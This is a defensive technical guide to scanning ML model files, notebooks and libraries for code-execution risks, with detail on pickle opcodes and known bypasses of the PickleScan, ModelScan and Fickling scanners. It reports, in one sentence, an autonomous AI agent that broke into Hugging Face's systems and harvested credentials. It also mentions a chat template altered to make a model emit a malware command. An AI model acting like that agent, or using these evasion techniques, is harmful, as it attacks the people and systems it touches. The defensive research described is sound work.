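# Scanning machine-learning models, notebooks and applications for format and library vulnerabilities

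## Why opening a model file can run code

A machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a description of the calculation that uses them. A model file stores the weights, and sometimes the description and program code as well. Training a large model is expensive, so people often download one someone else has trained, usually from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (project folders) on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

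Some model files can run code on any computer that opens them. Scanning means checking for such code before it does damage, both in model files and in the notebooks, libraries and applications that people build around models.

The danger comes from how programs save and reopen models. A model in use exists in the computer's memory as linked objects, such as arrays of numbers, layers and settings. To share the model, its maker has to convert these objects into a sequence of bytes, which programmers call serialization. Deserialization rebuilds the objects in memory from the stored file, and the library code that does it is called the loader.

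Opening a model file can run code because some formats store instructions as well as values. The loader carries out those instructions to rebuild the saved objects, so whoever wrote the file decides part of what the user's computer does. Many other model files contain only values, much as a photograph contains the colour of each dot, and the program that opens them supplies all the instructions.

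### Code or data, whole model or weights alone

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of five widely used machine-learning frameworks and sorts them in two ways. One is by representation. A code-based format stores a program's objects directly, along with what Python needs to reconstruct them. The main example is pickle, Python's built-in storage format. A data-based format describes the model as named parts and values, which the loader interprets. This description can be written in JSON, a plain-text notation, or protobuf (protocol buffers), a compact binary notation for structured records.

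They also sorted formats by content. A self-contained file holds everything the loader needs to restore the model in a single call. A weights-only file holds just the numbers, and the user has to supply the model's structure separately, normally as code. Either kind of content can come in either representation, as these examples from PyTorch and Keras (two libraries for building neural networks) and from Hugging Face's safetensors format show:

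| | Self-contained | Weights only |
|---|---|---|
| **Code-based** | A complete PyTorch model saved with pickle | A PyTorch "state dictionary", the learned numbers alone, saved with pickle |
| **Data-based** | A Keras `.keras` archive, with the structure in JSON | A safetensors file |

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes its layout. The file starts with the size of its header, followed by a JSON header that gives the name and data type of each tensor (an array of numbers), and then the numbers in binary. The layout has no place for a function to call or for the model's architecture, so loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. However, the architecture must then come from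 somewhere else, and if it comes as code from the same untrusted source as the weights, that code needs to be checked separately.

A state dictionary saved with pickle is still a pickle file, so an attacker can put into it anything pickle allows, including code that runs when the file is opened. A restricted loader guards against this by refusing everything outside a permitted set.

Data-based files that hold a whole model fall somewhere in between. Keras lets a developer wrap a Python expression as a layer of the network. The JSON description of that layer may then contain compiled Python code, which the loader will run if the user has turned off safe mode. TensorFlow's SavedModel format uses protobuf, yet Digregorio and colleagues class it as open to code execution by design. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, accept that an attacker could abuse some SavedModel operations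 in specific settings, but know of no real attack that did. ONNX, another protobuf format, limits a model to a fixed set of predefined operations. The term "data-based" therefore describes how a file is stored, which does not determine what the loader will do with it. Digregorio and colleagues also found six previously unknown flaws, each allowing code execution, in mechanisms that their makers advertised as security-oriented.

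### Pickle as a program for a small machine

The comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The file is a sequence of instructions, called opcodes, which the machine executes once each, in order, until it reaches a stop opcode. Instructions add objects to the top of a stack and remove them from the top. The machine also has a numbered store, the memo, for objects that the program will need again. Loading the file returns the object on top of the stack when the program ends.

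Most opcodes do routine work such as putting a number on the stack or gathering items into a list. A few reach outside the machine. A pickle whose only effect is to print a greeting goes through these steps:

1. Import the function `print` from Python's built-in functions and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "hello" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text into a one-item list of arguments.
4. Take the function and its arguments off the stack, call the function with them, and put the result back.
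5. Stop, and hand over whatever is on top.

Since `print` returns Python's empty value, `None`, loading this file would produce only that value. A file that also has to deliver a working model continues with the instructions that build one. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page demonstrates this by putting a call that prints a message in front of an ordinary stored sentence. When the file was loaded, the message appeared on the screen, and then the program received the sentence intact. If the extra call had printed nothing, the user would have had no reason to suspect it.

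The pickle machine has no loops, conditionals or arithmetic. *Never a dill moment* (2021), from Trail of Bits, a security firm that builds tools for examining pickles, traces the danger to the machine's import and call instructions. These pass control to ordinary Python, where those limits don't apply. An import alone can be enough, because Python runs a module's code when it imports the module.

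According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a pickle stores a function by name, without its code, so a file can only call functions that exist on the user's machine. This limit offers little protection, because some of Python's built-in functions treat any text they receive as a program and run it, and the file can contain that text.

Pickle allows function calls because legitimate files need them to rebuild some objects. The format has dedicated instructions for numbers, lists and other basic types, but not for objects that a library's developers define themselves. Those developers can instead name a function, and its arguments, to recreate the object at loading time. Kellas and colleagues give a toy example in which a library's tensor class registers a function that reads the weights from a file. A harmless model built with that library therefore contains an import and a call, just as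 a harmful one would. Much of the difficulty in scanning pickles follows from this, since a call alone does not show that a file is harmful, and a scanner has to determine which function the file calls and for what purpose.

Python's developers do not treat this behavior as a bug. With Python 2.3, they removed the existing checks and gave up what they call in source comments "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. In the documentation, they now tell users to unpickle only data they trust.

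A pickle is often stored inside another file, which further complicates scanning. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the loading of a pickle-based model into stages. First the framework's loader finds the pickle data, which may be inside a ZIP or TAR archive. The pickle machine then interprets the data, and the resulting objects make up the model. A scanner that looks for the pickle in a different place from the loader will examine the wrong bytes.

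### Vulnerabilities, malicious files and scans

A format vulnerability is a danger that comes from what a file format allows when a loader opens the file. Every pickle file has it, even those from careful and honest developers. Removing it requires switching to another format or restricting the loader, because updating the software alone doesn't fix it.

A library vulnerability is a flaw in the software that reads or runs a model, and the software's maintainers can fix it in a new version. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three in diffusers, a Hugging Face library, each with its own CVE, the public identifier of a known vulnerability. They let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this.

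A deliberately malicious file may use a format or library vulnerability, but it need not. In the main campaign Düzgün describes, the attacker appended a Windows remote access trojan to files in GGUF, a data-based format for language models. This kind of trojan gives an outsider control of the computer. Later the attacker changed the chat template, which the software applies to every prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan.

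A static scan examines a file or program without running it. For a pickle, the scan can list the opcodes and extract the name of every function the file would import. Hugging Face does this for the pickle files that users upload to its hub. The scan is safe, but somebody still has to work out from the listing what the file would do.

A dynamic scan runs the file or program in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the host's data, and records what happens. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes loading models while tracing the files they touched, the processes they started and their network access. Such a scan records behaviour however well the attacker has disguised the code, but only if the behaviour occurs during the run.

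None of these terms covers a backdoor in the weights. An attacker creates one by changing the weights, through training or afterwards, so that the model gives wrong or harmful answers when its input contains a chosen trigger and behaves normally otherwise. The file may be an ordinary safetensors file, and loading it runs no foreign code. Kellas and colleagues exclude manipulation of the weights from their threat model as a separate problem that needs its own defences, and scans of files and libraries don't cover it either. The security company Protect AI lists an "architectural backdoor" among the things its file scanner detects, but the term refers to a backdoor in the model's structure, which a scanner can read from the file, and not to one that the model has learned.

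### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, a user loads a file from an outside source. The attacker can choose every byte of the file and publish it under a name that resembles a popular model's, but has no access to the user's computer until somebody opens the file. Kellas and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to run arbitrary Python code. The code may run during loading, or it may run later if the file replaces one of the model's own functions with a harmful one that runs when the user calls it. A dynamic scan that stops once the model has loaded would miss the second case.

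Kellas et al. and Digregorio et al. both assume that the attacker has not tampered with the loading library. Kellas et al. treat the library as trusted and concentrate on what the pickle makes it do, whereas Digregorio et al. looked for mistakes in the loaders. A scanning programme has to cover both malicious pickles and loader flaws, because either way the attacker's code runs with whatever access the user's account has. The malicious pickles that researchers have found on Hugging Face collected system details, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's machine.

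The "user" who opens a malicious file can be an automatic process. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, exploiting two weaknesses in how its systems handled uploaded datasets. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected cloud credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The file was a dataset rather than a model, but any service that automatically opens uploaded files faces the same risk, as does a scanner that loads the files it inspects.

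### How common pickle and flagged files are

Kellas and colleagues tracked popular Hugging Face repositories for about two years. In their last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle models. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickles. Repositories containing pickles had over 2.1 billion downloads a month, but 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offer a safetensors version, so many of those users may never have opened the pickle.

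Qin and colleagues found a much lower share. Of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle models. This figure is not directly comparable with the 44.9% from Kellas and colleagues, because the two studies covered different populations and used different methods. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, including old ones still in heavy use, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues judged the format by file extension. Qin and colleagues started from extensions but then checked the doubtful cases and excluded 580 files that did not need pickle. New models may use pickle less than old ones do, but neither study measured that, and Kellas and colleagues found downloads of pickle models still rising at the end of their study period.

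The number of dangerous files depends heavily on how "dangerous" is defined. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the largest numbers. By 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories on Hugging Face and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per flagged model. Protect AI counts any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a reasonable policy for a scanner, but it means that 51,700 is not a count of malicious models.

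Searches for malicious models find far fewer. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues analysed more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face with a tool named MalHug and identified 91 as malicious. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Hugging Face's own labels show the same pattern in a smaller sample. Of the 8,859 recent pickle files for which Qin and colleagues could obtain a scan result, Hugging Face had marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as calling for caution and 21 as unsafe.

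## Listing what to scan and choosing a method

Scanning starts with an inventory, since a team can check only the files it knows it will load. The inventory lists every notebook and every model file, with the loader and version that will open each model file. It also lists every library the project installs, including indirect dependencies, and every outside service the project calls.

Take an invented example: an online shop builds a tool to handle returned goods, using three models downloaded from a model hub. The project has six items:

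1. `detector.pt`, a PyTorch model that finds the product in a customer's photograph.
2. `classifier.keras`, a Keras model that grades the damage.
3. A language model in safetensors format, with a configuration file, `config.json`, which summarises the customer's complaint on the shop's own server.
4. A notebook, a document that mixes text, code and saved results, in which the shop's developers test the two image models.
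5. A dependency lockfile, which lists the exact version of every library to install, direct or indirect.
6. A web application that sends the summary to a hosted language model, run by another company, and gets back a draft reply.

The loader's version belongs in the inventory because the same file can be harmless in one version of the loader and dangerous in another. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* gives the example of CVE-2025-1550, a Keras flaw disclosed in early 2025 that allowed a `.keras` file to run code during loading even with safe mode on. An entry that lists only "Keras model" doesn't show whether the organization is exposed to this flaw.

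A model is usually a folder of files. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* from OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, gives the example of the language model Qwen-7B, whose repository contains eight safetensors files of weights and a Python file that defines the model's configuration class. An inventory that records only the safetensors format would miss this code. Other repositories hold several compressed copies of one model, and the inventory should name the copy that the project loads.

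Models also turn up inside container images, which package an application with everything it needs to run. The security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private image registries exposed on the internet, according to MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems. About 70% of the registries let outsiders write to them, and the registries contained more than 1,000 different models. A copy in an image therefore needs its own entry in the scan list, as it may no longer match the file the team first downloaded.

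### Recording format, hash and revision

Whoever publishes a file chooses its extension, so a scanner that relies on the extension may read the file as one format when the loader will treat it as another. The opening bytes are a better guide. ZIP archives normally begin with the letters PK, GGUF files with GGUF, and newer pickles with a byte that introduces the version number. Safetensors files have no such signature, so a scanner has to check that the header, read at its stated length, is valid JSON.

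A file's opening bytes don't fully show what it contains. `detector.pt` and `classifier.keras` are normally both ZIP archives, and only their contents show that one holds a pickle and the other a JSON description. The GGUF files that Düzgün found also began normally but had the trojan at the end, so a tool should account for every byte.

The inventory should also record whether the chosen scanner supports each format. Digregorio and colleagues found that none of the scanners built into Hugging Face supported Skops, a format that the hub promotes as secure. For unsupported formats, JFrog's scanner returned "not a model" and Protect AI's reported "No issue". A user could easily mistake the second label for a clean result, although the scanner had not examined the file.

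Each file also needs a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from its bytes. Changing even one byte changes the string, so the team can compare hashes to confirm that the file it loads is the one it scanned. MITRE recommends this check for all AI artifacts.

A hash identifies a file but not where to download it, and a repository's contents can change while its name stays the same. Hugging Face identifies each saved state of a repository by a commit hash, which OWASP's examples use as the model's version. The shop's code will keep receiving the same files if it requests that commit, whereas requesting a branch such as "main" would return whatever the publisher uploaded last.

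Neither record shows that a file is safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes that hashes and signatures only verify a file against its source and can't reveal changes made before publication. In a 2023 exercise that MITRE describes, a researcher created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees asked to join and uploaded their models, which the researcher could then replace with malicious versions. Hashes recorded beforehand would have exposed a replacement, but not the fake account.

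### What a bill of materials records

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components, versions and models in a system. Many companies already keep one for software, called an SBOM. Ngo, writing for the software security group SAFECode, warns that an ordinary SBOM may leave out pre-trained models, weights, configurations and training data. The CycloneDX and SPDX standards now have provisions for them.

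Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7 of OWASP's CycloneDX, which covers models alongside software, services, dependencies and vulnerabilities. A model's entry can give its name, developer, supplier, exact revision and licence. It can also list each file in the repository and state whether that list is complete. A "pedigree" field names the models it was derived from, which helps with scanning because a compressed or converted copy is a new file, often from a different publisher. The entry can also include a model card, which describes the model's purpose, training data, performance and limitations.

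Version 3.0.1 of the Linux Foundation's SPDX standard (SPDX, 2024) covers models, datasets, provenance, integrity, licences and vulnerabilities. Its AI profile has fields for a model's type, role in the application, limitations and energy use. The conformance rules on SPDX's *AI* page require every AI package to have exactly one "concluded" licence, the one the record's author has determined to apply.

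Both standards serve documentation and compliance as much as security, and neither has dedicated fields for some things a scanning team needs to know: which function will open a model file, whether safe mode will be on, and which functions a pickle would import. CycloneDX allows custom properties, so the shop could add these itself. The model card fields are also dated. OWASP acknowledges that they closely follow an early TensorFlow toolkit and plans significant improvements in future versions.

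A file can be listed in a software bill of materials (SBOM) without having been scanned. According to JFrog's *ML Models* page, the company's "generic model detection" identifies a file's format for the SBOM but does not look for malicious content. The product also doesn't match models against CVEs, because JFrog considers models to lack traditional software vulnerabilities. Flaws such as CVE-2025-1550 are in the loader, which is another reason to give the loader its own entry.

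Suppliers' lists can also be wrong. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024) said that adoption had been slow and that many AI bills of materials were incomplete or inaccurate. The shop would do better to build its inventory from the files on its own machines and check it against suppliers' lists.

### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST has published only a preliminary draft on this subject, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025). It says that standard practices apply to software inventories when securing AI systems, but notes that AI embedded in purchased products can be hard to spot. Elsewhere it says that inventories should include AI models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. That list is a good template, but it appears under the use of AI for cyber defence, so it would be wrong to cite it as a NIST requirement for every AI project.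 NIST has since renamed the document the Cyber SI Profile, for "super intelligence", and was still reviewing comments on the draft in November 2026.

MITRE recommends checking pickles and similar files for calls that could execute code, start processes or open network connections, and checking models and software dependencies for known vulnerabilities. It adds that scanners should be able to handle files that a loader cannot fully open, because in 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found broken model files on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell. The malicious code ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner missed these files because it could only scan files that it could process completely. Hugging Face has since changed the scanner to catch this attack.

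OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* calls for a signed, up-to-date component inventory, file hashes and vulnerability scanning, including in development environments with access to sensitive data. It is sceptical of static inspection of models, which it calls "binary black boxes". That scepticism is mainly about hidden biases and backdoors, not the instructions in a pickle file, so it conflicts with MITRE less than it seems to.

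The Australian guidance, co-signed by agencies from seven other countries and updated in March 2026, covers the widest range. It recommends that organisations keep bills of materials for both AI and software, and a registry of tested and approved model versions. It also recommends static and dynamic testing for software. For models, it suggests considering scanners, but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify and advises users to assess it themselves. None of these recommendations specifies when a model file needs a dynamic scan as well as a static one.

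### Static and dynamic scans compared

| | Static scan | Dynamic scan |
|---|---|---|
| **What it can see** | The file's contents, including code that would run only in rare conditions | Effects on the computer, such as files opened, processes started and network connections |
| **Time** | Long enough to read and parse the file | Long enough to load and use the model, plus a few seconds for tracing |
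| **Cost** | Low per file, but the rules need constant updating | Higher: a sandbox, the right libraries, enough memory and a profile of normal behaviour |
| **Risk of running the item** | None, provided the scanner never loads it | Real, so the sandbox has to contain whatever happens |
| **Typical misses** | New techniques, unsupported formats, damaged files | Code that waits for a condition or a stage of use that the run leaves out |

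The few seconds come from measurements of RE-MOAT, the tracing tool that *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* introduces. On a laptop, without using a graphics processor, preparation took between 0.13 and 2.27 seconds on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 seconds. The added time grew roughly in proportion to file size while a model was loading, but size mattered little during prediction because matrix calculations don't generate system calls. These figures don't include the time needed to load the model. For a large language model, finding a sandbox with enough memory is likely to be a bigger problem than the tracing.

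Static scanners mostly detect attacks their makers already know about. After CVE-2025-1550 was disclosed, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI that named the flaw, but other scanners on the hub still missed examples of it weeks later. A dynamic scan can catch such an attack without a rule for the flaw by watching for connections to a remote server, which a model loaded from a local file has no obvious reason to make. Static scanners also raise false alarms. In a test by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan flagged about a quarter of the harmless models it scanned.

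What a dynamic scan misses depends partly on the tool. RE-MOAT traces loading and prediction for PyTorch and Keras, but only prediction for TensorFlow, and it does not trace training. It also works only on Linux, where code written to act on Windows might do nothing. A team can address these gaps by running the model on the system where it will be used, through each stage the team needs. RE-MOAT records forbidden actions without stopping them, so the sandbox has to provide the protection.

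### When a static scan is enough

For a model file from outside, a static scan is enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The format has no place for code or for the names of functions to call.
- Nothing else in the repository supplies code that the loader will run.
- The scanner supports the format and has read the whole file.
- The loader's version has no known flaw that such a file could exploit.

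If any of them fails, the team should add a dynamic run, unless the static scan has already found something clearly malicious, in which case the team can reject the file without running it. This is a working rule rather than a published standard, but it fits the split RE-MOAT's developers propose, in which static analysis rejects known patterns with little computation and dynamic analysis looks for new attacks and for those that act after loading.

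A dynamic run in which nothing happens should not overrule a static finding. If a pickle imports a function that can run system commands, and nobody can explain why the model needs it, the call may depend on a condition that the run did not meet. The team can often avoid this problem by choosing a safer format. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that such formats rarely have significant downsides and recommends them wherever possible.

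The shop's six items would need these scans:

| Item | Static scan | Dynamic run |
|---|---|---|
| `detector.pt` | List the functions that its pickle would import | Yes: load it and give it a test photograph |
| `classifier.keras` | Check the JSON for layers that carry code or name unexpected functions | Yes: load it and grade a test photograph |
| Safetensors model and `config.json` | Check the header and file length, and look for references to outside code | Only if the repository supplies code or another condition fails |
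| Notebook | Read the code and the saved results | Only if it came from outside the shop |
| Lockfile | Compare each version with records of known flaws | Only for unfamiliar packages, installed in a sandbox |
| Web application | Trace where customers' text and the model's replies go, and search for exposed keys | Yes: test a running copy with harmless data |

The hosted language model has no row because the shop never receives its file and so cannot scan it. The inventory can still record the provider, the model's name and version, the data the application sends, and the key it uses.

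## Reading pickle files without loading them

The shop's `detector.pt` contains a pickle, so a static scan has to establish which functions the file would import and what it would do with them. Pickle scanners generally work in five steps:

1. Find every pickle stream, or unbroken run of pickle instructions, in the file.
2. Disassemble each stream, which turns its bytes into a readable list of opcodes.
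3. Collect the globals, the Python functions and classes that the stream would import.
4. Judge those globals, usually by comparing their names with a list.
5. Report the result.

A mistake at any step can make a scanner report a harmful file as clean. Three open-source scanners show how the steps work: PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files; ModelScan, from Protect AI; and Fickling, from Trail of Bits.

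### Finding the pickle streams

`detector.pt` is a ZIP archive, and in current PyTorch files the pickle inside it is called `data.pkl`. Older PyTorch files may be TAR archives or several pickles in sequence. The *Fickling* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, lists eight PyTorch formats and warns that one file can be valid in more than one of them. The scanner and the loader may therefore read the same file as different formats.

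JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes two flaws that made PickleScan fail on files PyTorch could still load. In CVE-2025-10155, PickleScan chose its parsing method from the file's extension, whereas PyTorch looks at the contents. If the extension didn't match the contents, PickleScan returned an error without finding the harmful code, and PyTorch still loaded the file. CVE-2025-10156 involved the checksums that ZIP archives store to detect damage. PickleScan stopped scanning when a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch normally skips that check. JFrog reported both flaws in June 2025, and the maintainers fixed them that September in version 0.0.31.

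PickleScan's maintainers had already fixed four similar flaws by version 0.0.23, all found by Sonatype, another security company. One came from relying on file extensions, and two from inconsistent or altered details in ZIP archives.

These patches did not fix the underlying problem. Qin and colleagues used techniques published by Liu and colleagues to build seven test files, each storing a pickle in a TAR archive or in one of six compression formats. When loaded, the files only printed a message. The usual loading functions opened all seven, but the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of them.

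A scanner can reduce this risk by checking every format in which the file is valid. Letting the framework's own loader find the streams is a more thorough fix. The scanner will still fail on some files, and JFrog advises organisations to remove a model immediately if its scan fails for any reason.

### Disassembling the instructions

Python includes a disassembler for pickle files. The Python documentation's *pickletools* page gives the command to run it, `python -m pickletools` followed by the file's name. The disassembler decodes each instruction without executing it, so it doesn't import or call anything named in the file.

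There are 68 opcodes in all, according to Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*. Qin and colleagues sort the security-sensitive ones into three groups:

| Group | Opcode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Import** | GLOBAL | Imports the function or class whose module and name follow in the file |
| | STACK_GLOBAL | Takes a module and a name off the stack and imports that function or class |
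| | EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | Look up a number in a registry and import whatever the registry lists under it |
| **Invoke** | REDUCE | Takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function |
| | NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX | Create an object from a class and its arguments |
| | INST, OBJ | Create an object in an older way; INST also imports the class |
| | BUILD | Restores an object's saved state, and may call a method of the object to do so |
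| **Alter** | APPEND, APPENDS, ADDITEMS | Add items to an existing list or set |
| | SETITEM, SETITEMS | Add or replace entries in an existing dictionary |

Altering an object is usually harmless because the object is part of the model. It becomes dangerous when the file imports and alters an object that Python itself relies on.

A short example uses one opcode from each group. PyTorch usually keeps a model's learned numbers in an ordered dictionary, a table of names and values that preserves their order. Suppose that a file stores such a dictionary with a single entry, "weight", whose value is 0.5. Saved in version 4 of the pickle format, it disassembles into 16 lines. Five of these only copy an object into the memo, and one gives the length of the data that follows. The other ten do the work:

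| Byte | Opcode and value | What the pickle machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 4 | Note the version of the pickle format |
| 11 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'collections' | Put this text on the stack |
| 25 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'OrderedDict' | Put this text on top of it |
| 39 | STACK_GLOBAL | Take both texts off and import the class `OrderedDict` from the module `collections` |
| 41 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Put an empty set of arguments on the stack |
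| 42 | REDUCE | Call the class with no arguments, which creates an empty ordered dictionary |
| 44 | SHORT_BINUNICODE 'weight' | Put this text on the stack |
| 53 | BINFLOAT 0.5 | Put this number on the stack |
| 62 | SETITEM | Take the text and the number off, and store them as an entry in the dictionary |
| 63 | STOP | Hand over the dictionary |

Even this harmless file contains an import and a call, so the scanner's next task is to find out what the file imports.

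### Collecting the globals

A GLOBAL instruction contains the module and name, so a scanner can read them directly. STACK_GLOBAL takes them from the stack, so the scanner has to work out which two strings would be on top. PickleScan and ModelScan did this by looking back through the earlier instructions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that a counting mistake left one position out of this search. A name stored there caused an error instead of a finding in the two tools and in Hugging Face's online scans. PickleScan fixed the mistake in version 0.0.27.

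Fickling translates the whole pickle into an equivalent Python program. Its own version of the pickle machine works through the opcodes symbolically, writing down each import and call without performing it. For the dictionary above, the translation would import `OrderedDict`, call it and add an entry. A reviewer can then see the arguments as well as the names. However, Fickling once left imports of Python's built-in functions out of its translations, which hid them from its later checks, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1370* (2026). Its developers have since added these imports.

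The extension opcodes are harder to handle because they contain only a number, which Python looks up in a registry that is empty by default. A pickle can add an entry to the registry and then import it by number, so the name of the imported function never appears in an ordinary import instruction. To find the name, a scanner has to track the file's earlier changes to the registry.

Qin and colleagues discovered this blind spot and built two test files that only print a message. ModelScan scanned both and found nothing wrong, while Fickling crashed on both. PickleScan raised an alarm, but only because it did not recognise the import that gave access to the registry, and it did not identify the function the file would call. The researchers told the affected parties before publishing. Their fix is to record every change to the registry and to treat an extension import as sensitive when its target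 is uncertain. A simpler precaution would be to send any model with an extension opcode for review, since the registry starts out empty.

### Judging globals by their names

Once it has the names, a scanner needs a policy for them. The three scanners differ most in how they treat a name that their developers never considered:

| Scanner | Main policy | Treatment of an unknown name |
|---|---|---|
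| ModelScan | Denylist | Passes it |
| Fickling | Allowlist, alongside a denylist and other checks | Flags it |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist together | Calls it "suspicious" |

Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In picklescan* points out that PickleScan does not count names in its middle category, "suspicious", as issues, so a file can pass with several of them. Teams using PickleScan have to decide for themselves whether to reject such files.

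A denylist's coverage depends on how well its maintainers know Python and its libraries. The third flaw that JFrog reported, CVE-2025-10157, arose because PickleScan compared full module names exactly. Even when a dangerous module was on its list, PickleScan rated code from a submodule as suspicious rather than dangerous. Version 0.0.31 fixed this too.

Other gaps were simple omissions. Before version 1.0.1, PickleScan missed a standard Python class that a pickle could use to create empty files, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-56304*. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes another gap, fixed in version 1.0.4, that allowed a file to run arbitrary code. GitLab's *GHSA-5hwf-rc88-82xm* (2026) reports that Fickling's denylist also lacked at least three standard-library modules that can run system commands.

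An allowlist avoids the need to foresee every dangerous function, but somebody has to decide what is safe. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) sets four conditions for an import:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or get hold of ones already loaded.
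- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

The company inspected the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and added the harmless imports to an allowlist for machine learning. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it scanned, but they tested its default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in items such as `set` and `bool`. Almost every real model needs more than that.

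The company made its malicious test files by inserting code into files from its clean set, so its result is weak evidence about attacks built in other ways. A later bug affected Fickling versions up to 0.1.11, in which an earlier check marked every import as already reported and the machine-learning allowlist check therefore skipped them all. As a result, Fickling's general safety check could call a harmful file likely safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) lists version 0.1.12 as the fix.

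JFrog, which sells a scanner, prefers a well-maintained denylist, arguing that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off. The 99.6% figure suggests that this can happen, at least with a badly chosen list. Fluid Attacks prefers an allowlist, arguing that researchers can find dangerous functions faster than maintainers can block them. The gaps found in 2025 and 2026 support that argument. For files from unknown publishers, an allowlist suited to the models in use is the safer starting point, because a missed function can let an attacker take over the machine, while a false alarm wastes someone's time.

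### Reading the report

A scanner's report can be as short as one line per finding. In the example on PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions* page, PickleScan names the file, reports that the file imports `eval`, and counts one infected file and one dangerous global. `eval` is a built-in Python function that runs text as code.

Automated systems usually rely on the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. PickleScan returns 0 if it found nothing, 1 if it found malware and 2 if the scan failed. ModelScan uses the same three codes and adds 3 if it found no supported files and 4 if the command contained a mistake, according to Protect AI's *ModelScan* page. A system that blocks a model only on code 1 would let through every file the scanner could not read. ModelScan can also list the files it skipped, which is useful when a repository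 contains several formats.

The summary can also be misleading. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a malicious file containing a value that Python's pickle loaders accepted but PickleScan could not parse. PickleScan printed an error, followed by a summary listing no infected files and no dangerous globals. Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the file was clean, but loading it ran a system command.

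Some developers have changed their scanners to handle such files. The scanner described in PyPI's *Standalone pickle security scanner extracted from ModelAudit* lowers its verdict if it meets a parsing error, a time limit or a file that ends too early. Cisco used a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of odd inputs, and fixed two crashes so that its scanner continues past unexpected data. These changes work best together, because a scanner that continues can find the harmful part of a damaged file, and users can see from a lowered verdict that the scanner may have missed something.

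Fickling explains its results in more detail than the other two. In one example from its documentation, it rates a file "overtly malicious" because the file calls `eval` and never uses the result. The unused result is a useful clue because a model file normally calls a function to obtain part of the model, so a call whose result is never used probably has some other purpose.

### Why a name alone cannot settle the matter

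The names of the functions a pickle imports are not always enough to judge whether it is safe. For example, the pickle in an Ultralytics YOLO model, which finds objects in images, may import `builtins.getattr` when the model loads. This built-in function fetches part of an object by name. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous through an object that looks harmless.

Qin and colleagues looked at how real models use `getattr`. A YOLO11 model uses it to fetch its detection layer's `forward` method, which performs the layer's calculation. Another model uses it to look up fixed training settings, such as how often to save progress. Neither model then accesses files, the network or other programs, but PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged both.

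The three scanners also flagged all 21 recent files that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe, but Qin and colleagues inspected the instructions in each file and found nothing malicious. Many of the files were fine-tuned YOLO models.

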